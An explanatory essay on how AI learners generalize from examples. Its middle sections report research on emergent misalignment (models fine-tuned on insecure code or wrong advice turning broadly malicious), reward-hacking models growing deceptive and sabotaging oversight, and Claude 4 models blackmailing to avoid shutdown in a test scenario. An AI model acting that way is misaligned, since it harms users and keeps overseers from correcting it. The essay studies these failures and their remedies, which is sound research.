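To measure which hypothesis a model's answers matched, they used the F1 score. If *Y* is the set of things the model accepts and *H* is a hypothesis's extension, the score is

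$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|Y \cap H|}{|Y| + |H|}$$

The score is 1 when the set of numbers a model accepts is identical to the set a hypothesis describes, and 0 when the two share nothing. A model that accepts every number up to 100 scores 0.67 against "even numbers" but only 0.13 against the seven powers of two (counting 1). The researchers recorded how often the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples had the highest score, and how high that score was. If a model is sensitive to suspicious coincidences, both figures should rise as it sees more examples.

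With the plain prompt, the models answered yes too often. Llama did so on 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people. Only GPT-4o improved when given three or four examples, and only slightly. With the knowledge prompt, GPT-4o's answers to the number game closely matched people's. Most of the other models also began to favour the smallest hypothesis, though less consistently, and Gemma showed no clear pattern. The chain-of-thought prompt helped GPT-4o about as much, but with it Llama and Mistral sometimes did no better than random guessing on numbers.

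When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether particular numbers were even, prime and so on, it scored 0.98, so its trouble with the plain prompt didn't come from ignorance of these properties. They conclude that a model's sensitivity to coincidences depends on whether it has access to the possible hypotheses.

The knowledge prompt may have made the task easier in another way, though. Suppose a model accepts a number only if it has every listed property that the examples share. After seeing 64 alone, it accepts only 64, which scores 0.5 against the smallest hypothesis, "powers of eight" (1, 8 and 64). After it sees 64 and 96, the shared properties are being even and being divisible by 4 and by 8. The model then accepts the 12 multiples of eight, which is the smallest remaining hypothesis, and scores 1. Its agreement with the smallest hypothesis doubles even though it only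 eliminates properties and never compares the sizes of hypotheses. A stricter test would add examples that rule nothing out, like the second and third Dalmatians. The city game adds one city at a time, so some of its sets could be used for this test.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations before GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, roughly as the chain-of-thought prompt got GPT-4o to do, so the failures with the plain prompt may not carry over to them.

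### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers containing security flaws, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

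*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley and colleagues also trained models. One contained secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Neither made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because its answers were the same as in the original experiment, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough to cause the effect.

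Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each domain, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts, counting a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Models trained on any of the sets of wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

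Fine-tuning can make a model over-generalize, but only to an intermediate level of abstraction. Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks that the models could pass by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

The rates are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Rates also vary between questions. In one evaluation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 across questions, where higher is safer.

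The effect may also be more fragile than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but attributes much of it to differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, further training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. Other groups have reproduced the original finding with many models and datasets, but the misalignment rate from one training set may partly reflect features unrelated to harm.

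### What the stated purpose changes

A Bayesian learner would also interpret insecure code differently when a teacher had asked for it. Suppose a well-meaning assistant writes insecure code for 1% of ordinary requests and for 90% of requests that ask for it, while a malicious assistant does so 90% of the time in both cases. Each insecure answer to an ordinary request then favours malice by 90 to 1, but an insecure answer to the teacher favours neither hypothesis, because both assistants are equally likely to give it when asked. The reasoning resembles Gergely and colleagues' explanation of the head-touch experiment with infants.

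Later tests contradicted this calculation's prediction that a model trained on the teachers' requests will behave well everywhere. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version passed the standard evaluation but gave misaligned answers when the prompt had a similar educational framing. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with or without the framing.

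*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found the same with a short instruction mentioning a class on cybersecurity, though only in a small fraction of answers. The instruction didn't ask for anything harmful, and the original model gave no misaligned answers when given it. The models trained with the educational purpose also wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without it.

The stated purpose therefore seems to have limited the models' misbehaviour to narrower conditions without eliminating it. Similarly, a learner told "only blue mugs tonight, because the white ones are borrowed" might ignore the reason and remember only that evenings with borrowed mugs are special. An evaluator who asks only the standard questions would miss the remaining misbehaviour.

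### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code over-generalized, even though the size principle seems at first to predict that they would learn a very narrow lesson. If a malicious assistant would receive coding requests half the time, just 20 examples that all involve code should favour "harmful only in code" over "harmful everywhere" by about a million to 1.

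The explanation may be that fine-tuning doesn't treat the choice of requests as evidence. Zhang and colleagues, who followed Betley and colleagues' settings, trained their models to predict the answers but not the requests. For requests *q*<sub>i</sub> and answers *a*<sub>i</sub>, this kind of training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid q_i)$$

One model might write insecure code but be otherwise harmless, while another writes the same code and is malicious in every other conversation. Both give the training answers the same probability, so they have the same loss. As in weak sampling, where examples are chosen independently of the goal to be inferred, six thousand examples are no better than six for distinguishing the two. Which model training produces therefore depends on whatever plays the role of a prior.

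That prior seems to favour the broad solution. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2026 Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of general and narrow misalignment, and found the general solution much easier to reach. We can think of each solution as a program. "Give harmful answers, but only about code" is longer than "give harmful answers" because it adds a condition, just as "blue and mug" is longer than "mug". Very small changes to the weights can be enough to cause broad misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights by adding the product of just two lists of numbers.

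Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules, looking for one that would limit the harmful behavior to financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was meaningfully safer elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted its training data, the more misaligned it became. But the researchers changed only the schedule, so other ways of training might still produce narrower generalization.

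To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that are each active only occasionally. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

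If ordinary training on human writing has already given the model a representation of malicious characters, fine-tuning only has to make that representation more active. Wang and colleagues found further support for this in reinforcement learning, where rewarding wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy. The scores contained very little information, so most of the detail in the resulting behaviour must have come from the model itself.

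Harmless data can also cause this kind of over-generalization. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a study by Betley and colleagues in which data such as outdated classifications of birds unexpectedly changed a model's apparent identity. A model that writes about birds as people once did could have learned either old bird names or an old-fashioned character, and both fit the data.

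### Contrasts and forgetting

Ordinary conversations in a fine-tuning set can rule out "harmful everywhere", just as a demonstrator who puts a plate aside rules out "tableware". *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, made by fine-tuning each of two small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advocacy of extreme sports. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Five of the six showed negligible misalignment on unrelated questions, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (± 8 percentage points).

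A strict Bayesian learner would find the sixth model puzzling, because thousands of harmless chats should have ruled out general malice. But those chats don't rule out other hypotheses, such as "harmful when the question resembles one about money". *Conditional misalignment* warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour in this way rather than remove it, so that it appears only with particular triggers.

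Some of the change may come from catastrophic forgetting rather than generalization from the examples. Fine-tuning on new data can overwrite what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. Both sets of answers produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones produced more. The upvoted answers give no reason to infer malice, so forgetting is a more natural explanation for their effect.

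Forgetting safety training can't explain everything, because Wang and colleagues found similar effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never received any. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few specific areas such as responses to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did.

### Good behaviour that stays close to its examples

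Developers who want a model to behave well run into the opposite problem. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute this largely to gaps in the models' safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of chats, and its lessons did not carry over reliably to the scenario, in which the model used software tools on its own.

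The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on cases similar to the test. They generated scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

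| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining them with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The third and fourth rows used the same kind of scenario as the second, but the researchers added instructions for the assistant to explain its values when generating the answers, then removed those instructions before training. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These examples are much less like the test, but they worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the text.

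The models differed more outside the test. Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on ethical advice had the best overall score on an earlier version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

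Another result suggests that the advice data generalized well because of the reasons the assistant gives. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. The questions were still about users' dilemmas, so their distance from the test can't explain why the full dataset worked.

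The reasons given in the answers may help in the same way that a demonstrator's explanation does. An assistant that doesn't blackmail an engineer might object to coercion, have a rule about that particular situation, or have overlooked the opportunity. In many of the first set of transcripts, the assistant ignored the opportunity, which fits all three interpretations. If the assistant explains that coercion would be wrong whatever its goal, the narrower interpretations become less likely. Such an explanation also moves up the chain of means and ends.

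Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. These contained no demonstrations of the test, but training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The researchers can't yet say exactly which features of the stories matter, and they worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models.

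The problem persists in newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December account of Anthropic's interpretability work, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But some fixes do generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer behavioural audits and on larger models. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged methods that improved only one.

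### How far the Bayesian comparison goes

The evidence on priors fits the Bayesian account best. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A model's state before fine-tuning also helps to predict where it will misbehave afterwards. Zhang and colleagues could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in safety scores between questions using only the internal activity that each question produced before fine-tuning.

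More varied training examples can also help a model generalize more broadly, as expected. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to a set of training chats, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for any of the requests, but the model still improved faster on the test scenarios. A learner that has seen good behaviour only in plain chats can't rule out the goal "behave well in plain chats". Examples with irrelevant tools help rule it out, just as seeing a white mug chosen rules out "blue mugs". However, the improvement was small, and it doesn't show that the model compared hypotheses.

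Researchers can't put numbers on the account in this case because nobody knows how many possible answers count as malicious, or what prior probability GPT-4o gives to being malicious. Without a separate measurement, such as Soligo and colleagues' comparison of the two solutions, a researcher could attribute any over-generalization to the prior.

The result of fine-tuning also depends on the order of the examples, which wouldn't affect a Bayesian learner's posterior if the examples were independent given the hypothesis. Such a learner should settle on a single hypothesis that fits both insecure code and harmless chats, whichever it saw first. The models in *An Emergent Mirage* instead switched back and forth as their training data changed. In those models, the latest examples seem to have partly overridden the earlier ones.

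## How to act while the level is still uncertain

After one blue mug, the most probable goal in the kitchen example is "mugs", with probability 0.58, so a learner that acts on its best guess will load a red mug as well. This would ruin the red mug if it is hand-painted and the dishwasher strips the paint. The learner's choice should depend on how much harm its mistakes would do as well as on what it believes.

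Suppose that loading an object is worth 1 if the demonstrator wants it washed and −5 if she doesn't, and that leaving it alone is worth 0. The learner can also ask her, which costs 0.2 for the interruption and reveals the answer. If *p* is the probability that the object belongs, the average values are

$$\text{load} = p - 5(1-p) \qquad\quad \text{leave} = 0 \qquad\quad \text{ask} = p - 0.2$$

A learner that asks loads the object only if she says yes, so it never pays the 5.

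| Object | Probability that it belongs | Load | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another blue mug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red mug | 0.65 | −1.08 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Plate | 0.075 | −4.55 | 0 | −0.12 |

The learner should load the blue mug, ask about the red one and leave the plate. If the demonstrator can't answer, the learner should leave the red mug too. It then behaves as though the goal were "blue mugs", even though it considers "mugs" more probable.

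More generally, let *b* be the benefit of a right action, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is best when

$$\frac{c}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With the original values, the learner should ask if *p* is between 0.2 and 0.96, load the object if *p* is higher, and leave it if *p* is lower. If it can't ask, it should load the object only if *p* is above *L*/(*b* + *L*), or 0.83. Changing the original values can change what the learner should do, even if its beliefs stay the same.

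| Circumstances | Red mug | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | Ask | Leave |
| A mistake costs only 0.3, because nothing would break | Load | Leave |
| Asking costs 0.8, because she is asleep | Leave | Leave |
| A right action is worth 5, because guests are at the door | Ask | Ask |

One answer can also settle what to do with several objects. If one plate belongs, they all do, so with three dirty plates the value of asking rises from −0.12 to 0.03, which makes the question barely worth the interruption. Unreliable answers lower the value of asking. For the red mug, it falls from 0.45 to 0.33 if she answers wrongly one time in twenty.

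### Which question to ask

Information theory measures how much an answer tells the learner in bits. A yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when the learner can partly predict the answer:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

On average, asking about the red mug would remove 0.93 bits of the learner's uncertainty, and asking about the plate would remove 0.38. The learner's uncertainty about all four hypotheses is 1.30 bits, so the question about the red mug would remove most of it. An open question, such as "What goes in?", could remove all of it but would take her longer to answer. *Beyond Labels* (2026) estimates this trade-off for people judging the sentiment of words. In one type of question, going from four words to eight added at most one bit of information and about two and a half seconds of answering time.

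Bits measure information about the goal here only because her answer depends on the goal alone. If the learner asked which of two identical sponges she would pick up, it couldn't predict her answer, but the answer would reveal nothing about her goal.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier method makes this mistake. The method requests demonstrations from places where it is least able to predict the demonstrator's actions. One test grid had a "jail", a square with no way out, where every action was equally good. The demonstrator moved at random there, so the method kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and never learned anything useful. Two methods that measured information gain found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

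An informative question can also be useless if neither answer would change what to do. Suppose the only dirty things left are five plates. Asking about the red mug would still provide 0.93 bits of information, but neither answer would by itself justify loading a plate. Asking about the plate would provide less information but is worth 0.18, because a "yes" would get all five washed.

Bajgar and colleagues give an example with the same structure. In one place, the first action has a reward of either 5 or 7 and the second has a reward of 1, so the first is clearly better. In another, each action probably has a reward of 3 but might have a reward of 2, so it is unclear which is better. An older measure of uncertainty scores the first place higher, so a learner using it would ask there.

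Their main method instead requests the demonstration likely to reveal most about the learner's possible mistakes. It estimates whether the learner's current choice is correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative action. They prove a limit on the average number of demonstrations the method needs before the learner is probably close to the best policy, even if the demonstrator sometimes errs.

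On a grid with only two starting squares, a version that gave more weight to squares the learner would visit made no serious mistakes after 50 questions, while methods that tried to learn the whole reward did worse. When the learner could start anywhere, the two approaches did about equally well. Asking about decisions seems to help most when much of what the learner doesn't know will never affect what it does.

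### How many questions this saves

Choosing questions well can save a person a lot of time. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied assistive devices, such as exoskeletons, whose users try a new setting and say whether they prefer it to the last one. In simulations with 30 users who cared about eight outcomes, the learner had to predict preferences with no more than 10% error. It needed 958 comparisons when it chose settings at random, 563 when it chose them for information gain, and 413 with a new method that looked one step ahead.

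The new method predicts the possible results of each trial, then picks the trial that should leave the least uncertainty about a whole group of close comparisons. At two minutes per trial, it took nearly 14 hours, about 18 fewer than random choice. On an easier test that left out the closest comparisons, about 50 trials were enough.

Information gain alone was less dependable. As the number of outcomes grew, it eventually needed more comparisons than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select comparisons from regions with little data, where hypotheses disagree mainly because each extrapolates differently. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that the most informative comparison is between behaviours the robot currently rates as equally good, so a user may keep seeing mediocre options and conclude that the robot isn't learning.

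A robot that has already seen demonstrations can focus its questions on what they left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to a person. The system keeps what the demonstrations showed about the laptop, discards what they seemed to show about the person, and assumes that a nearby apple doesn't matter. Its questions then tend to compare movements that differ in how close they come to the person.

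In simulation, this improved the robot's performance by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions helped, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. But the robot started with a correct list of the unclear features, which it would normally have to work out for itself.

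Telling people what to focus on also had a drawback in the simulations. When only one feature was unclear, performance rose and then fell, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem. In the kitchen, a robot that asks only "Does colour matter?" won't learn whether washing the red mug matters more than leaving room for a saucepan.

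Park and Collins found that leaving out an outcome users cared about did much more harm than including one they didn't care about. A learner that asks only about colour, even if its questions are good, may not discover that the demonstrator is sorting by size.

### Conservative concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to be careful about conditions nobody thought to mention. According to Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, the learner should look for a simple concept that covers as few things as possible. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" is simple, but it includes −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>, which are unlike the examples in other ways. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and much narrower. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it isn't simple, and it would never allow a new case.

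In the main example, a machine has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five things that aren't burritos. None of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito, so the simplest concept that separates the two groups doesn't exclude poisoned burritos. A designer could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but would then need another with ricin, and so on for every poison. A conservative learner would make something similar to the five burritos it had seen, which happen to be safe.

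The concept has to describe the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to plans. A conservative machine would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build a burrito with nanotechnology.

Staying close to the demonstrations protects against harms that the decision calculation misses. None of the four kitchen hypotheses includes lead glaze, so the calculation can't assign a probability to it. A learner that stays close to the demonstrated mugs might avoid lead glaze without representing it.

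However, the rule doesn't specify how much simplicity to give up for a narrower concept, so after one blue mug it could favour either "mugs" or "blue mugs". A Bayesian learner makes this trade-off using its prior and the size principle.

Conservatism fails when the person wants something unlike the examples. If all five burritos contained beef, the machine might refuse to make a vegetarian one. In the kitchen, a conservative learner might leave the red mug dirty even when washing it by mistake would be harmless. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine could point out an unusual step and let the user check it first. The machine would then use conservatism to decide what to ask about, but this works only if the user can see what is wrong with the step.

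A powerful machine might also search for whatever scores highest on some other measure among everything the concept allows. It could then find a dangerous exception that still counts as conservative.

One commenter on Arbital doubts that teaching a learner to stick to clear cases needs separate work. If some procedure can establish whether a thing is a burrito, a learner rewarded through that procedure already has reason to stick to clear cases. If there is no such procedure, the commenter thinks the learner is unlikely to extend the concept as intended. But even when a check exists, it may come too late. The demonstrator will notice that the paint has come off her mug only after the damage is done, while a cautious learner would have avoided the damage.

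### Inverse reward design

The same problem arises when a person writes down a reward function instead of demonstrating a task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava.

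The researchers' robot treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants in the places she had in mind. For each possible true reward *w*, it calculates how likely she would be to write the function *w̃*:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta \times \text{average true reward, in training, of a robot that follows } \tilde{w}\bigr)$$

The number β represents how good a designer she is. The training maps contained no lava, so her choice is equally likely under true rewards that differ only in how they score lava. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay at the prior, just as recordings from a kitchen with only blue mugs provide no evidence about red ones.

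The robot still has to choose a route. Averaging over the possible rewards wouldn't help if the prior considered lava as likely to be good as bad, because the average would be neutral. Instead, the robot draws a sample of possible rewards from the posterior and picks the route ξ whose worst score is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w \in \text{sample}} R_w(\xi)$$

In grid worlds with 5% lava, this robot avoided the lava far more often than one that took its reward function literally. It also coped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, with some squares registering as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot went to a target that registered on both sensors, so it didn't need to work out which one Alice had meant to reward.

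Considering only the worst case ignores how probable it is. If the probability of "blue mugs" fell to 1%, loading a red mug would be worth 0.94 on average, but its worst case would still be −5. A sample of 20 hypotheses would leave out "blue mugs" about 82% of the time, while a sample of 500 would almost always include it, so the robot's caution would depend partly on how many hypotheses it sampled.

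A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Its behaviour also depends on the baseline it compares its options with. If the baseline is staying where it is, the robot may refuse to move whenever it is very uncertain. Using typical behaviour in training as the baseline worked best in the researchers' tests, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

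The method also fails if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. The robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward function used those labels. It then had to find a reward based on the raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and estimate its uncertainty about that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later combined the method with such questions.

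### Keeping hypotheses that disagree

A robot can plan for several hypotheses only if it has kept them, but neural networks usually settle on one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that trains one network to keep several. For example, if every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. Its label for a photograph of a cow on sand would show which one it was using.

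DivDis gives the network several outputs, called heads. Each head has to classify the labelled photographs correctly, but the heads also see unlabelled photographs from the new setting, and training discourages them from making related predictions there:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \text{error}_i + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j)$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are independent. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. An optional third term keeps a head from giving the same answer for every photograph. Afterwards, someone labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the most accurate head.

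Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. Two independently trained networks combined were right 34.8% of the time, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%. Both had presumably learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

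The method protects against settling on a shortcut before anyone has considered the alternative. It needs unlabelled examples in which the features don't always occur together, so a robot trained in a kitchen with only blue mugs would need pictures from other homes. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simple case in which a version of DivDis finds the right hypothesis only if the unlabelled data are balanced, while a rival method succeeds under quite different conditions.

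DivDis is also poorly suited to nested hypotheses. Every blue mug is a mug, so predictions from "blue mugs" and "mugs" can't be independent unless everything is a mug. The penalty therefore pushes heads away from such pairs and towards pairs that only partly overlap, such as "mugs" and "blue things". This can help a learner decide which feature to generalize on, but it helps less in deciding how broadly to generalize.

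Stuart Armstrong calls the broader task concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define in *Concept Extrapolation* as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. ACE, a proprietary system, attempts this using unlabelled data and diverse hypotheses. *CoinRun* describes its use on the game in which agents ran past the coin.

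Generating possible extensions doesn't show which is right. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, gives two examples. A new combination of sausage and bread may or may not be a hot dog, and in relativistic physics more than one quantity could be called "mass". A demonstrator may likewise have no settled view, as with the cast-iron pan. The learner can then ask her to decide, but it shouldn't treat her answer as something she had wanted all along.

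### How far up the chain of ends to go

If the dishwasher breaks down while a helper is loading it for a dinner party, the helper could stop, wash the dishes by hand, or phone the guests to postpone. Each option goes further beyond the original request than the one before.

Christiano's *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* distinguishes a narrow learner, which serves the goals a person is currently pursuing, from an ambitious one, which works from her preferences about the long run. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* instead defines narrow value learning as getting the behaviour people want within a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. By this definition, a system that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, and one that works out her life goals and helps her reach them is very general. The system doesn't have to represent a goal, so simple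 imitation counts as narrow value learning.

When a commenter asked about the difference, Shah replied that the two definitions described the same thing in different ways. But they can classify the same system differently, because Christiano's concerns the chain of means and ends and Shah's concerns the breadth of situations. A robot that loads dishwashers in any home, without knowing why people want clean dishes, would be low on the chain but cover a broad domain. One that understood a host's plans for the evening, but could help only in her kitchen, would be higher on the chain and cover a narrow domain.

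A helper has reason to serve the immediate request because the person's plan may rest on things the helper doesn't know. For example, she may have chosen the dishwasher because the sink leaks. She can also see whether the helper is doing what she asked and correct it if not. Christiano adds that where her preferences are unclear or inconsistent, a narrow system needs only to do as well as a person would and make improvements that people would reliably recognize. An ambitious system has to settle questions people are unsure about, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and Christiano finds it unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

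The case for serving the deeper aim is strongest when carrying out the request would not achieve it, as when a helper keeps loading a broken dishwasher. Christiano also accepts that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that using it only to correct small errors in people's plans would waste most of this ability.

Christiano nevertheless gives three reasons to think narrow learning could achieve a lot. A machine could use all its ingenuity on goals that are useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources while leaving people in control of them. It could help people think through what they want by removing errors they would recognize as errors. And people with capable assistants could form more sophisticated plans of their own. In each case, people still decide on the long-run aim. However, the first reason depends on the machine understanding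 "meaningful control", and it has to draw the boundary of that concept correctly, just as it does with "burrito". Christiano answers that the machine can keep asking its users as circumstances change.

The earlier calculation helps show how far up the chain to act. Suppose each step up is a guess with a 90% chance of being right, and the penalty for a wrong action is still 5. A helper that can't ask should act only if its probability of being right is above 0.83. It should therefore act one step up, where the probability is 0.9, but not two steps up, where it is 0.81. If it can ask, and the penalty for asking is the same as before, it should ask in both cases. Mistakes also tend to do more harm higher up, since cancelling a dinner is harder to undo than washing a plate.

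A helper can still consider goals it shouldn't act on and tell the person what it notices. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to point out bugs it wasn't asked to fix.

When the dishwasher breaks, the helper can wash the dishes by hand without deciding whether the host mainly wants clean dishes or wants to be ready for her guests, because washing by hand serves both aims. Postponing the dinner helps only if she would rather postpone than use paper plates, so the helper should ask her before phoning anyone.
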